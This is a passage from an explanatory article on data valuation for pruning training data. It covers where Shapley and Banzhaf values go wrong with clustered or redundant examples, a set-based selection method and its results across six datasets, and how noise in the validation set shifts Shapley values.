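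If eight points form clusters of three, two, two and one, and each cluster is worth the same, keeping the four points with the highest Shapley values means keeping the single point and any three of the four points in the pairs. These cover three clusters, the same as the average for four points chosen at random. The best choice, one point from each cluster, covers all four. If each cluster's worth is instead proportional to its size, all eight Shapley values are equal and can't be used to rank the points.

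There were signs of the same problem on CIFAR-10 with Banzhaf values, which also penalise large clusters. Pruning by these values beat random pruning until about half of the images were gone. After that, values estimated from 10,000 trained models did much worse than random, while values estimated from 1,000 stayed slightly better. More precise scores led to a worse choice of data, which is consistent with the theory, although this result comes from one dataset.

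Their alternative keeps a separate score Tᵢⱼ for the effect of each training example i on each test item j. For a chosen set, the total effect on item j is vⱼ, the sum of Tᵢⱼ over the chosen examples. The method looks for the set of the required size that maximises

α × the sum of vⱼ − (1 − α) × the sum of max(vⱼ − κ, 0)

where both sums run over the test items. The constant κ is a soft limit on the useful effect on one item, and α determines how strictly the limit applies. At the recommended α of 1/2, any effect beyond κ adds nothing. Further copies of an example then stop being attractive once the test items they help have reached the limit.

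The scores come from 5,000 models, each trained on a random 3% of the data. Such small training sets affect how redundant examples score. If any one of ten copies is enough for a test item, each copy scores about 0.97⁹ = 0.76, the chance that the other nine are absent. One or two copies can then account for the whole effect, and the limit discourages choosing more. With 1,000 copies, every score would be almost zero, so the scores would give no reason to keep any of them.

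Brajovic and colleagues tested their method on six datasets, keeping between 5% and 30% of the training data. It was the most accurate method in 24 of 36 comparisons with its default settings, and in 28 with settings tuned for each dataset. With 5% of the CIFAR-10 images, it reached 43.1% accuracy, compared with 33.2% for Banzhaf values and 31.5% for random pruning. An older optimisation method based on influence functions did slightly better, at 45.6%. On the nomao dataset, their method with default settings did worse than random pruning when 30% of the data remained.

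These results support choosing examples as a set, but the comparison did not include Data Shapley. The researchers also found that the best set of one size can be a poor starting point for another, so no single ranking can be right for every size. Because the method still adds up scores for individual examples, it doesn't account for examples that work only in combination.

### The effect of the test set

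All of these rankings also depend on the data used to measure utility. In *Validation-Induced Shapley Shifts*, Shen, Yang and Liu (2026) kept the training data and a five-nearest-neighbour classifier fixed, and added random noise to the features of the validation set, the held-out items used to measure utility.

In both artificial two-class data and records of credit card defaults, the values moved closer to zero as the noise increased, and fewer training examples had positive values. Moving a validation item changes which training examples are closest to it, and so which of them get credit for classifying it correctly.

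To find out which validation items caused the change, Shen and colleagues repeated the experiment with only two at a time. When both were far from the boundary between the classes, noise reduced the number of training examples with positive values by about 700. The reduction was about 500 when one was near the boundary and about 300 when both were. Noise in items near the boundary mainly narrowed the range of the values.

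Noise that shrank all the values by the same factor wouldn't change their order or any selection based on it. But people often delete every example with a negative value, and a noisier validation set can change which examples those are. The study measured the values but didn't retrain a model after deleting data, so it doesn't show how much this would lower accuracy.

Shen and colleagues propose a correction that calculates separate scores from the validation items near the boundary and those far from it. It rescales each set of scores to the spread it had before the noise, then shifts the combined scores until the original proportion is positive. On six real datasets, the corrected scores had nearly the same spread and proportion of positive scores as the originals, but this is close to guaranteed because the correction sets both quantities to match. The correction also requires scores from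 a clean validation set, and anyone who had those could use them directly.
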